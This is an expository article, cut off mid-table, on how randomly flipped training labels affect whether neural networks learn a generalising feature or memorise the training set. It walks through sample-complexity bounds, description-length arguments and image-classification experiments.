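# How random label noise affects whether neural networks learn a simple feature or memorise the training set

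## What flipped labels do to the evidence for a feature

Label noise means that some of the examples from which a machine-learning system, such as a neural network, learns have wrong labels. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes these weights in small steps so that the network's output for each example moves closer to that example's label, which might be the name of the object in a photograph or the answer to a sum. Tired annotators, ambiguous pictures and faulty software all produce wrong labels. Researchers also deliberately flip some labels at random, because how a network treats wrong labels helps show how it has fitted the right ones.

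A network can fit its training labels by learning a feature, meaning a property of the input that also predicts the labels of unseen examples. It can also memorise, which means fitting an example's label in a way that does not carry over to other examples. On a clean training set, both give the right output for every example. Random flips distinguish them because no property of the input predicts which labels were flipped, so a network can fit those labels only by memorising them. The experiments test which of the two a network does when it could do either, and how many more examples it needs to learn the feature as the share of wrong labels rises. They also test whether noise stops a network from learning the feature, or whether the network still learns it but memorised errors obscure it.

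### A rule and twenty exceptions

A researcher generates a hundred random strings of twenty binary digits, labels each with its third digit, and trains a network on them. Training accuracy is the share of these hundred strings that the network labels correctly, and test accuracy is the share it labels correctly among other strings. A network that has learned the feature "copy the third digit" scores 100% on both. A network that has memorised the hundred labels and guesses at random on all other strings also scores 100% in training, but only about 50% on the test.

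Now the researcher flips twenty of the labels. The flip rate, written η, is 20%. Twenty training examples are flipped and eighty are clean, and each flipped example has a given label, which is wrong, as well as a true one. The network that only copies the third digit drops to 80% training accuracy and keeps its 100% on new strings. The lookup table keeps its 100% and its 50%. A network may also copy the third digit everywhere except on the twenty flipped strings, which it stores one by one, and then it scores 100% on both. (In a real network a stored exception can spill over onto similar inputs, so the test score may fall somewhat short.)

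Many papers report the flip rate as the share of examples relabelled, but a relabelled example can get its true label by chance. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) give the conversion in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. If the new label is drawn uniformly from K classes, it is correct with probability 1/K. With ten classes, relabelling 20% of the examples therefore makes 18% of the labels wrong on average, and relabelling all of them makes 90% wrong. Here η always means the share of labels that are actually wrong.

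The timing of the flips also matters. Fixed noise flips a label once, before training, so the network trains on the same wrong label on every pass through the data and can memorise it. Fresh noise redraws the flips at every step, so the same string appears with different labels at different times and there is no lasting error to memorise.

### Networks can fit labels that mean nothing

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a network of ordinary size can memorise a whole training set. They replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with random ones, and kept the photographs, networks and training settings the same. A small version of the Inception image network, with about 1.65 million weights, fitted every random label but classified only 9.78% of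 unseen photographs correctly, which is chance level for ten classes. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted its whole training set, and it classified 85.75% of unseen photographs correctly.

The result also held on the much larger ImageNet dataset, which has 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes. A network fitted 95.2% of the random labels with the same settings that had worked for the true ones. Training took longer, but only by a small constant factor. Standard methods for reducing overfitting did little to prevent memorisation. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels. The one exception was a version of AlexNet that failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels when trained with weight decay. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with random pixels, the network began to fit sooner than it had with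 random labels on real photographs. They guess that this is because random images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes it easier to attach arbitrary labels to them.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can produce any n labels on any n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Their construction orders the inputs by position along a direction where no two inputs coincide (d weights). Each of the n hidden units has a threshold just below one input's position (n weights), and its output is zero below the threshold and rises steadily above it. The lowest input therefore activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on. The n output weights are then set in order. The first gives the lowest input its correct label, and the second corrects the next input without affecting the lowest, because the second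 unit outputs zero there. For CIFAR-10 this construction needs roughly 102,000 weights, and the Inception network had sixteen times as many. A network large enough to fit every training label, including flipped ones, is called over-parameterised. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and the experiments were needed to show that ordinary training finds them.

These findings ruled out a popular explanation of why networks do well on unseen data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if networks generalised because they can represent only a few simple functions, they should have failed to fit random labels, and training error should have stayed high. But it fell almost to zero. So when an over-parameterised network learns a feature, it could have memorised the whole training set instead.

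Wholly random labels leave no feature to learn, so they cannot show what a network does when it could either learn a feature or memorise. Zhang and colleagues therefore also varied the fraction of CIFAR-10 labels they randomised, from none to all. The networks fitted the training labels perfectly at every step, while their error on unseen photographs rose steadily to 90%, the rate for random guessing. So at intermediate noise levels, the networks had learned something that applied to new photographs and had also memorised the wrong labels. The steady rise in error could mean either that they learned the useful features less well, or that they learned them about as well but the memorised mistakes interfered with the output.

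### Telling a learned feature from a stored example

The main test of whether a network has learned the feature is its accuracy on unseen examples with clean labels. The labels must be clean because flips in the test set limit the score a network can reach. *TESLA* (2026), which trains networks on parity rules with flips in both the training and test sets, gives this limit as one minus the flip rate. In the example with the strings, a network that copies the third digit perfectly would score 80% on a test set with 20% flips, which a careless reader might take as a sign that it had learned the rule imperfectly.

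The network's outputs on the flipped training examples also provide evidence. Outputting the true label suggests that the network is applying the feature, while outputting the given label suggests that it has memorised the mistake. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, recorded how often each happened after every pass through the data while a plain network learned to recognise handwritten digits. They point out that a network can match some of the given labels by chance, because its errors will sometimes coincide with those introduced by the noise. This effect is large with two classes, because there is only one wrong label for each input. A network that errs on 30% of all inputs, regardless of which labels were flipped, will match 30% of the flipped labels. With ten classes and errors spread evenly over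 the wrong ones, it would match about 3%. Baygorrea and Gomes therefore subtract the chance level and rescale the result so that zero means no memorisation and one means complete memorisation.

Accuracy on clean unseen examples and predictions on the flipped training examples together largely show whether a network has learned the feature, memorised the training set, or done both. If accuracy is high and the network predicts the true labels of the flipped examples, it relies on the feature alone. If accuracy is high but it predicts their given labels, it has learned the feature and memorised the exceptions. If accuracy is at chance and it predicts the given labels, it is behaving like a lookup table. Training accuracy alone is of little use once it reaches 100%, but a network that stalls near 1−η on the given labels, where η is the fraction flipped, has probably learned the feature without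 memorising the flipped labels.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, add a sign of memorisation that can be checked without true labels. They trained image networks from different random starting weights on the same random labels. The networks agreed on the training images, which they had memorised, but made different predictions on new ones. Networks trained on real labels agreed on both training and new images. Different networks can find the same feature because it is in the data, whereas a memorising network's predictions between its stored examples depend on its starting weights.

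Low test accuracy is weaker evidence that a network lacks a feature than high test accuracy is that it has one. A network may carry information about the true labels in its inner layers and still output the memorised ones. Ketha and Ramaswamy tested this on networks trained on partly random labels. Using only the corrupted labels, they described the region that each class occupied in the activity of a single layer, then assigned each new image to the class whose region lay at the smallest angle to the image's own activity. In all but one of their settings, this classifier, applied to at least one layer, was significantly more accurate on unseen images than the network itself. In the best case for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, it more than doubled the network's accuracy. This suggests that the noise at least partly hides the feature rather than destroying it. It does not quite prove that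 training built the feature, since a layer may also contain such information simply because it passes on much of the image.

Fitting flipped labels does not necessarily make a network generalise worse. Harutyunyan (2023), in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, treats memorising wrong labels as the simplest of several forms of memorisation, and notes that theorists have found settings in which it hardly changes the test error. In typical deep learning it does considerable harm. Measurements are needed to tell which case applies.

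### What a flip costs when there are two classes

Label noise makes a feature harder to find by weakening its correlation with the labels. Suppose there are two classes, with the labels and the feature's predictions written as +1 and −1, and a fraction η of the labels is flipped at random. The correlation is the average of the prediction times the given label. If the feature is always right, this product is +1 on clean examples and −1 on flipped ones, so the correlation is (1−η) − η = 1−2η. It is 1 without noise, 0.6 at 20% flips and 0.2 at 40%. A feature's predictivity is the share of examples on which it gives the true label. A feature with a predictivity of 90% has a correlation of 0.8 without noise, and noise shrinks it by the same factor, to 0.48 at 20% flips.

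A correlation of 0.2 can be hard to detect because irrelevant digits also correlate with the label by chance. In the example, nineteen of the twenty digits have nothing to do with the label, but each will still agree with somewhat more or fewer than half of the labels. Over n examples, these accidental correlations have a typical size of 1/√n. With a hundred strings and 20% flips, the third digit agrees with about 80 of the given labels and an irrelevant digit with 50, give or take 5, so the feature stands out by six standard deviations. At 40% flips, the third digit agrees with only about 60, and at least one of the nineteen irrelevant digits is quite likely to do as well by luck. Reaching six standard deviations at this flip rate takes 900 strings, compared with 36 for clean labels.

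The feature stands out by (1−2η)√n standard deviations, so the number of examples needed for the same certainty grows as 1/(1−2η)². That is 1.6 times as many as with clean labels at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. At 50% the labels are independent of the feature, so no number of examples is enough.

The law is much older than the experiments on deep networks. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagined a customs official who learns to spot smugglers from luggage inspections that sometimes go wrong. The official has a finite list of R candidate rules, one of them true, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest inspection results. How many results are enough, if the official wants a rule with an error below ε and accepts a probability δ of failing? Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under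 Label Noise*, states the bound in full and proves it. It is enough to have

m ≥ 2 ln(2R/δ) / (ε²(1−2η_b)²)

examples, where η_b is any known upper limit on the flip rate that is itself below one half.

The proof is similar to the example with the strings. A rule with true error r disagrees with a noisy label when the rule is wrong and the label is clean, or when the rule is right and the label is flipped. The probability of this is r(1−η) + (1−r)η, which equals η + (1−2η)r. Noise therefore multiplies the differences between rules' error rates by 1−2η but keeps their order. The true rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, and every rule with an error of ε or more disagrees with at least η + (1−2η)ε. The official can pick out a good rule if the measured disagreement of every candidate is within ε(1−2η)/2, half the minimum gap between them, of its long-run value. By Hoeffding's inequality,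 which limits how far an average is likely to fall from its expectation, the chance of a larger deviation is at most 2·exp(−mε²(1−2η)²/2) for a single rule. Requiring this to be at most δ/R, so that the chance of any of the R rules deviating this far is at most δ, gives the bound.

For a thousand rules, an error ε of 10% and a 5% risk of failure, the formula gives about 3,300 examples at 10% flips and 53,000 at 40%. If the labels are known to be clean, Angluin and Laird's simpler argument shows that 100 are enough, because a single disagreement is then grounds to reject a rule. The factors from 1.6 to 25 compare noise rates under the same method, so they leave out the extra examples needed once a rule can no longer be rejected for one disagreement. Some of that extra comes from looseness in the proof. Caro (2020), in *Binary Classification with Classical Instances and Quantum Labels*, proved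 an upper bound that grows as 1/ε instead of the older 1/ε², with the factor 1/(1−2η_b)² unchanged. Caro also concluded from an earlier lower bound that no method can improve on this rate, so the noise factor comes from the problem itself and not from the proof.

The learner does not need to know the flip rate η in advance. As examples accumulate, the fraction of labels that the best rule disagrees with settles near η. Angluin and Laird's procedure uses this fact. It starts from the assumption that the rate is below 1/4, which the learner checks against the best rule's disagreement. If the check fails, the learner raises the bound to 3/8, then 7/16, and so on.

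The bound gives the number of examples needed to identify a feature, but not the amount of computation needed to find it. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements with the labels is NP-complete even for simple rules of the form "these particular digits are all 1", so no known method stays fast as the number of digits grows. A neural network trained by adjusting its weights in small steps may miss a feature even when the data contain ample evidence for it.

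The bound also depends on the flips being random. Diochnos compares this case with Massart noise, in which the flip rate can vary between examples but stays below one half, and malicious noise, in which an adversary chooses what to corrupt. An adversary who can alter both inputs and labels can prevent any learner from reaching a target error of ε by corrupting a share ε/(1+ε) of the data, or about 9% when ε is 10%. Even without an adversary, an average flip rate below one half does not guarantee that the true rule will fit the labels best. Angluin and Laird give an example with two items, both truly positive. One makes up 10% of the data and has its label flipped 60% of the time; the other makes up 90% and has its label flipped 48% of the time. On average 49.2% of the labels are wrong, so the true rule disagrees with that share of them. The false rule that only the common item is positive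 disagrees with 47.2%, and more data makes it more likely that this rule will fit the observed labels better than the true one. Uniform random flips are milder because they do not favour any wrong rule over another.

### When a rule is cheaper than a list

The correlation argument compares a true feature with useless ones, but a network can also store the labels without using any feature. One way to compare learning a feature with storing the labels is by which gives the shorter description of the training labels. This is the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. In the two-part form set out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), the total description length is the length of the model plus the length of whatever the model leaves unexplained. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses the principle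 to distinguish memorising data from understanding its regularities. The description length of a memorising system grows with the size of the dataset, while that of a compressed rule depends on how complicated the regularities are.

Suppose that the inputs are already known, so that only the labels need describing. With two equally common classes, a plain list of n labels costs n bits. A feature costs some fixed number of bits, B, however many examples there are. In the example with the strings B is about 4.3, the number of bits it takes to name one digit out of twenty. If there are flips, the description must also say where they are. There are as many possible lists of exceptions as there are ways to choose ηn examples out of n, and naming one of these lists takes about nH(η) bits, where

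H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1−η) log₂(1−η)

is the binary entropy. It is 0 when there are no flips and 1 when half of the labels are wrong. The feature with its exceptions costs B + nH(η) in total, and this is less than n once

n > B / (1−H(η)).

The switching size is the number of training examples above which a network would use the feature to predict unseen examples, if it always followed the shorter description of the training labels. For example, a feature might take 50 bits to describe, with 20% of the labels flipped. With 100 examples, the exceptions take 72 bits, bringing the total to 122, so the plain list of labels is shorter at 100 bits. With 200 examples, the exceptions take 144 bits and the total is 194, slightly shorter than the 200-bit list.

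| Flip rate η | Correlation left, 1−2η | Examples needed to detect the feature, relative to clean labels | Bits saved per example, 1−H(η) | Idealised switching size for B = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.53 | 94 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.28 | 180 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 | 0.12 | 421 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 | 0.029 | 1,721 |

The two calculations start from different questions and come out nearly the same. As η approaches one half, 1−H(η) approaches (1−2η)²/(2 ln 2), so the switching size grows as 1/(1−2η)² as well, with an extra factor of about 1.4. The size of the feature enters both in the same way. To single out one of R rules takes log₂ R bits, and the logarithm of R is what appears in Angluin and Laird's bound. In either case the number of examples is the number of bits in the feature divided by the evidence that one example supplies, and noise acts on the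 evidence per example. (Where two features compete, only the examples on which they disagree supply any.)

All of this is a calculation about codes, and real networks need not follow it. B has no fixed value, because how easily a network can extract a feature from its input, the feature's availability, depends on the network's design. A rule that takes one line to write down may be very hard for a given network to represent. Code length also doesn't determine training time. Zhang and colleagues found that fitting random labels took only moderately longer than fitting true ones, although the code for random labels is vastly longer. Attri and Guth found that the number of times a network has to see an example before it has memorised the whole set can fall as the set grows, even when the labels have no structure in common, which would not happen if the network stored them as independent entries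 in a table.

Some evidence suggests that the calculation nonetheless predicts the right direction of change. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) estimated a fixed description length and an added length per example for several candidate features, then calculated the dataset sizes at which the feature giving the shortest description changes. Networks trained on datasets of different sizes changed their reliance on the features at the predicted sizes. However, the change was gradual, whereas the calculation predicts a sharp switch, and the comparison was between features rather than between a feature and a memorised list. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that the amount a language model stores about its training text rises with dataset size up to a point, then declines as knowledge that generalises replaces information about single samples. The paper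 suggests that the model fills its capacity first. If so, memorisation stops because capacity runs out, and a network with spare capacity could keep storing examples well past the dataset size at which a feature would give a shorter description. Testing how far the idealised switching sizes hold requires measuring the sizes at which networks actually switch, which researchers have done for modular addition and parity rules.

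### Why many classes tolerate more noise

Flipping half the labels removes the evidence for a feature when there are two classes, but not when there are more, because the wrong labels are then spread across several classes. In addition modulo 113, for example, the answer is one of 113 numbers. If 80% of the training answers are wrong, spread evenly over the 112 wrong possibilities, any particular wrong answer appears with a probability of 0.8/112, or about 0.7%. The right answer appears 20% of the time, which makes it 28 times as common as any single wrong one.

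With N classes and errors spread evenly among the wrong labels, a rule with true error r disagrees with a share η + (1 − ηN/(N−1))·r of the given labels. For N = 2 the factor in brackets is 1−2η, as before. The factor reaches zero at η = (N−1)/N, when the true label is no more common than each wrong one. This threshold is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and just over 99% for 113. Relabelling all of a ten-class dataset at random, as Zhang and colleagues did, also gives η = 90%.

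Listing answers modulo 113 takes log₂ 113, or 6.8, bits per example. If a rule predicts the true answers and 80% of the given ones are wrong, recording the exceptions takes H(0.8) bits per example for their positions and 0.8 × log₂ 112 for the wrong answers, or 6.2 bits in total. The rule still saves 0.65 bits per example. In a two-class problem, a rule saves 0.53 bits per example with only 10% of labels flipped. By this estimate, 80% wrong answers modulo 113 multiply the switching size by about ten, slightly more than 30% flips do with two classes.

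For ten balanced classes, Baygorrea and Gomes report that 59% of a clean label's information survives a flip rate of 20%, 33% survives 40%, 14% survives 60% and 2% survives 80%. With two classes, 28% survives a flip rate of 20% and 3% survives 40%. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of classes, since flipping 40% of labels removes much less of the information with ten classes than with two.

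This advantage depends on the wrong labels being scattered across classes. In pair-flip noise, every wrong label is the next class along, so a 3 can only turn into a 4. All the errors on a given class then give the same wrong label, and at a flip rate of one half that label is as common as the true one, however many classes there are. Baygorrea and Gomes kept their pair-flip rates at 40% or below for this reason.

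When noise is scattered evenly in a ten-class problem, the share of the labels' information that survives rises again once more than 90% of labels are wrong. It reaches 5% when every label is wrong, because a label that is never right rules out one class. Baygorrea and Gomes trained networks on handwritten digits with every label wrong. Accuracy on unseen digits fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, but the predictions still contained information about the true class because the networks had learned which answer to avoid.

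## Images with wrong labels

Zhang and colleagues showed that an image network trained on partly random labels both learns something useful and memorises the errors, but they did not show which happens first. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks trained on real data first fit patterns that many examples share, and fit the exceptions later. Networks trained on random labels have no shared patterns to fit first, and fit the examples independently. When only some of the labels are random, accuracy on clean unseen images rises early in training and then falls, while accuracy on the given training labels keeps rising.

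This order suggests that a network may learn a usable feature before it memorises anything. Later experiments on images tested how much label noise the feature can withstand, whether it remains after the network memorises the training set, and whether the results hold when the label errors are not random.

### Adding wrong labels without removing right ones

Flipping labels in a fixed dataset both adds wrong labels and removes right ones. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) separated these effects in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* by keeping every clean example and adding α randomly labelled examples for each one. With ten classes and α = 100, 11 of every 101 labels are right, counting the random labels that are right by chance. The flip rate is 89%, just below the 90% threshold for ten classes.

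The trained networks were tested on clean labels from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images.

| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Flip rate η | Network | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 89% | 4-layer convolutional | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82% | 101-layer ResNet | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 83% | 18-layer ResNet | 70% (true class among the top five guesses) |

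Accuracy depended heavily on the network's design. On MNIST at α = 100, a perceptron with no hidden layers reached only 40%. Networks with more hidden layers lost accuracy more slowly as the noise increased, and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, lost the least. The larger networks were therefore more robust to label noise, even though they had more capacity to memorise.

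The network needed more data as label noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the convolutional network needed about 2,000 clean examples with 10 noisy labels per clean one (α = 10), and about 10,000 at α = 50. Rolnick and colleagues describe the required number of clean examples as growing slightly faster than linearly with α. The total number of labels, clean and noisy, grows much faster, from about 22,000 to about 510,000 in this case.

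These figures are close to those expected from the correlation argument. With α random labels for each clean one, noise shrinks the difference between a good rule and a bad one by a factor of 1+α, whatever the number of classes. The total number of examples needed should then grow as (1+α)². Since one example in 1+α is certain to be clean, the number of clean examples needed should grow as 1+α. Going from α = 10 to α = 50 should therefore multiply the number of clean examples needed by 51/11, or 4.6, and the measured increase was fivefold. Noise thus raised this number by roughly the same factor for a deep network trained in small steps as it would for an idealised learner that compares rules one by one.

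Rolnick and colleagues explain the robustness by the way training averages over examples. At each step, the network adjusts its weights to suit a batch of examples, 128 in most of their experiments. The random labels in a batch pull in different directions and largely cancel, while the clean ones pull together. In the limit of an infinitely large batch, the quantity that training minimises is proportional to

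−log p(true class) − (α/N) Σₖ log p(k),

where p(k) is the probability the network gives to class k and N is the number of classes. The first term rewards confidence in the true class. The second is smallest when all classes get the same probability, so random labels make the network less certain without favouring any wrong answer. For ten classes and α = 100, the best the network can do is to give the true class a probability of 10.9% and every other class 9.9%. That is a very unsure network, but its top guess is always right.

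A small convolutional network trained on this formula, with no noisy labels, did not lose accuracy as α grew. With real noisy labels, batches of 256 gave better results than batches of 32. Noise also lowered the best learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Both results fit the explanation, since noise leaves less usable signal in each batch.

Wrong labels do the most damage on images that resemble the ones the network has to classify. Rolnick and colleagues added randomly labelled images to CIFAR-10. Images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, reduced accuracy only about half as much as mislabelled CIFAR-10 images did, and images of static did no measurable harm.

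### Early learning and later memorisation

Baygorrea and Gomes tracked both learning and memorisation through training. They used a plain multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 512 units and about 670,000 weights, and trained it on MNIST with fixed label noise for 200 passes through the data. They spread the flipped labels evenly over the nine wrong classes and ran every flip rate with ten random seeds.

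| Flip rate η | Flipped examples given their true label after pass 5 | Best accuracy on clean test images | Pass with the best accuracy | Pass by which 10% of flipped labels were fitted | Pass by which 50% were fitted | Test accuracy after pass 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 43.0% |
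| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 20.0% |

After five passes, the network gave at most 3% of the flipped examples their given label. Its accuracy on the given labels was close to 1−η, as expected of a network that relies on the feature alone. Memorisation began around passes 10 to 12. Test accuracy peaked earlier, between passes 3 and 6, so a small part of its decline came before much memorisation was measurable.

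Wrong labels lowered the network's peak accuracy relatively little, from 98.6% with clean labels to 94.8% with 60% of the labels wrong. Accuracy then fell as training continued. By pass 200 the network had fitted 96% to 98% of the flipped labels, and its error on unseen images was close to the flip rate. This is roughly the error that would result if the network gave each new image the label of a similar training image, whether or not that label was correct.

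The result also held with a different training method. Plain stochastic gradient descent, unlike the Adam method used in the main runs, fitted at least 99.9% of the given labels in every run. Test accuracy again peaked early, then fell by about 40 percentage points on average. Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing instead of digits, showed a similar pattern under evenly spread noise.

Stopping training early preserves the feature, as expected if the network learns it before memorising the labels. At a flip rate of 60%, training to the end left accuracy 52 percentage points below that of the best pass. Stopping at the pass with the highest accuracy on 1,000 held-out images reduced the gap to 0.4 points, even though those images also had noisy labels. A method called Label Wave, which needs no held-out images, reduced it to 0.2 points. It stops training when the share of training images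 whose predicted class changes from one pass to the next reaches its first minimum. At a flip rate of 80%, the gaps were 2.0 points with held-out images and 1.1 points with Label Wave. Neither method requires knowing which labels are wrong.

The perceptron ended at 20% accuracy with a flip rate of 80%, whereas the network of Rolnick and colleagues kept 91% accuracy at a flip rate of 89%. A likely reason is that Rolnick and colleagues made most of their noisy examples by repeating the clean images with new random labels. One image then carried many contradictory labels, and no network can fit them all. A shortage of clean data does not explain the difference. An 80% flip rate corresponds to α = 8, and the perceptron had 12,000 clean images, several times what Rolnick's convolutional network needed at α = 10.

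Repetition may not be the whole explanation. In a control experiment with 2,500 clean MNIST labels, Rolnick and colleagues took the noisy examples from other images instead, and the results were essentially the same. MNIST has only enough images for 23 noisy examples per clean one, so the control could not reach the highest dilutions. Rolnick and colleagues also chose the learning rate that performed best at each noise level, which favours settings where the network memorises little. Their curves show what a network can learn from very noisy labels, but not what it will output after long training on labels it can memorise.

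Networks commonly fit correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones, as Arpit and colleagues found, but not always. A network provably follows this order in one simple mathematical model, but a network trained on modular addition can fit the flipped labels first.

### How memorisation changes the training signal

The accuracy curves show when a network memorises, but not whether memorising differs in kind from learning a feature. To look for a difference, Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, computed the gradient of the loss for the network's last layer on each example, which determines the direction in which that example pushes the layer's weights. Examples that share a feature should push the weights along a few common directions, while exceptions that have nothing in common should push them in many.

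They measure the effective rank of these gradients. To compute it, they subtract the average gradient, find the independent directions in which the rest vary, and let pₖ be the share of the variation along direction k. The effective rank is exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ). It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 10 if ten directions share it equally. Scaling all the gradients up or down leaves it unchanged, so it does not fall merely because the network's errors get smaller.

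In a ResNet-18 trained on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, the effective rank rose as the network began to fit the flipped labels and fell once it had fitted them. The peak was higher at higher flip rates, going from 29 with clean labels to 63 at 20% flips, 79 at 40% and 97 at 60%.

Bathula and Joshi then removed examples one at a time, at the point in training where the rank was highest, to see which ones were raising it. When half of the labels were flipped, 95% of the 100 examples whose removal reduced the rank most were flipped ones. Difficulty alone does not explain this, because correctly labelled images with a high loss contributed almost nothing to the rank, while flipped examples that the network had already memorised contributed a great deal.

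This supports the idea that convolutional networks, at least, fit shared structure along few directions and exceptions along many. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Flipped examples made up 69% of its top hundred, compared with about 50% of the training set. The measure is a poor general detector of wrong labels because it identifies the most extreme cases well but separates the rest only moderately. In several settings the rank began to rise before test accuracy began to fall, but Bathula and Joshi defined the start of the rise using the later peak, so the rise could not have served as a warning during training.

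### True labels inside networks that output wrong ones

Ketha and Ramaswamy tested whether the feature survives memorisation, using their single-layer classifiers, which were built using only the corrupted labels. With 72% of the MNIST labels wrong, a perceptron classified 32% of unseen digits correctly, while the classifier built on its best layer classified 83% correctly. The figures were 26% and 74% for a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, and 20% and 44% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

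Some of this improvement comes from the classifier, not the network. The classifier summarises thousands of images per class by a region of simple shape, so it cannot store individual exceptions, and random errors partly average out. Ketha and Ramaswamy tested this by applying the same method to networks with random, untrained weights. These also did better than the memorising networks at all but low noise rates. In most cases at least one trained layer did better still, which suggests that training contributed too. The MNIST perceptron with 72% wrong labels was an exception, so its jump from 32% to 83%, the most striking, is not evidence that training on the noisy labels had built a feature.

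A second version of the test gives the classifier the true training labels after the network has trained on the corrupted ones. This measures how well the layer separates the true classes, but no longer what someone could recover from noisy data alone. For the ResNet-18 with 72% wrong labels, accuracy rose to 66%, compared with 80% for the same kind of network trained on clean labels. With the true labels, at least one trained layer in every model tested outperformed the untrained network, so memorisation had not erased all the benefit of training.

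The true labels of memorised images can often be recovered in some networks but rarely in others. Ketha and Ramaswamy used the corrupted-label classifier to relabel the training set. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST with 18% of the labels wrong, it corrected 94% of the wrong labels and made about 1% of the right ones wrong. With 72% of the labels wrong, it corrected 72% of the wrong ones. In a similar network on CIFAR-10, it corrected 18% at the lower noise rate and 6% at the higher one, and in an AlexNet on CIFAR-100 it corrected fewer than 1% at every rate. They had used some correctly labelled images to choose the layer for this test. On the harder datasets, a layer could therefore help to classify new images while reproducing the memorised errors on the training images.

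In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) made all the labels random. They then tested the features just before the network's final layers by using them to find each test image's 20 nearest training images and assigning it the most common true label among them. An untrained ResNet-18 scored 40.6% on CIFAR-10 by this measure. After memorising the random labels, it scored 12.4%, barely above chance, so memorisation had removed nearly all the class information that random weights preserve. The loss was concentrated in the later layers, and the score for the earliest layer tested fell only from 36.9% to 34.3%.

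The result was very different with data augmentation, which shows the network a newly altered version of each image every time. The alterations were crops, flips, colour changes and blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. The network again fitted every random label on the original images, but this time the features scored 76.2%. Training on true labels gave 83.6% without augmentation and 91.3% with it. On CIFAR-100, augmentation also raised the score for random labels, from 5.0% to 42.7%. The score before training was 16.6%.

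The random labels cannot be the source of these features. Anagnostidis and colleagues argue that augmentation creates more versions of the images than the network has the capacity to memorise separately. To fit the labels at all, the network has to match different versions of the same picture using features that stay constant across them, and those features also help to tell kinds of object apart. The earlier layers developed the useful features and did not fit the random labels, while only the last few layers memorised them. For about 3,000 passes neither the training loss nor the quality of the features improved, and then both improved quickly.

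A network can therefore memorise random labels without losing useful features, but whether it keeps them depends on what else training requires. When only some of the labels are random, fitting the clean ones rewards keeping these features, but when all the labels are random, nothing in the data does so without augmentation.

### Errors that follow a pattern

The results so far rely on wrong labels being spread across classes. Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that favour particular classes. They used 20 noisy MNIST labels for each clean one. With the noise spread evenly, the true class made up about 14% of the labels on its images and each wrong class about 10%. They then skewed the noise towards certain wrong classes until the most common wrong label was as frequent as the true one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under even noise until just before the two were equally frequent.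 Favouring classes that the network easily confuses with the true one did slightly less harm than favouring random ones.

A network can tolerate a pattern in the errors as long as the true label remains the most common one, but it may still learn the pattern. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) found in *Distributional Generalization* that when part of one class is labelled as another in the training set, the trained network makes the same substitution on test images.

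Baygorrea and Gomes found that when pair-flip noise changed 40% of the labels to the next digit, the network had already learned the substitution after one pass through the training set. It classified 21% of the images with flipped labels as the next digit, but it did the same with about 19% of all images in a class, whether or not their labels were flipped. Almost none of this was memorisation, since it hardly depended on which images had wrong labels. The network began memorising individual flips several passes later. At a pair-flip rate of 10%, the early substitution rate was under 1%.

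Human labelling errors depend on the image as well as on its class. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the CIFAR training images. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time. Taking the majority vote reduced the error rate to 9%, while choosing a wrong label whenever any of the three workers had given one raised it to 40%. The resulting datasets, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, let researchers compare human errors with artificial ones on the same images.

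Many of the mistakes were between similar things. Workers swapped trucks and automobiles in roughly 25% to 30% of cases, far more often than other pairs. Within a class, workers made different mistakes on some groups of similar-looking images than on others, and a statistical test ruled out chance as the explanation. The error rate of the majority vote is further evidence that the mistakes were not purely random. It was 9%, but would have been about 6% if the workers had erred independently, equally often on every image and evenly across the wrong classes.

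To measure the harm this does, Wei and colleagues generated artificial labels with the same rate of confusion between each pair of classes, but assigned the errors to images at random. They trained a ResNet-34 in the standard way on both sets of labels.

| CIFAR-10 labels | Flip rate η | Test accuracy with human errors | Test accuracy with artificial errors |
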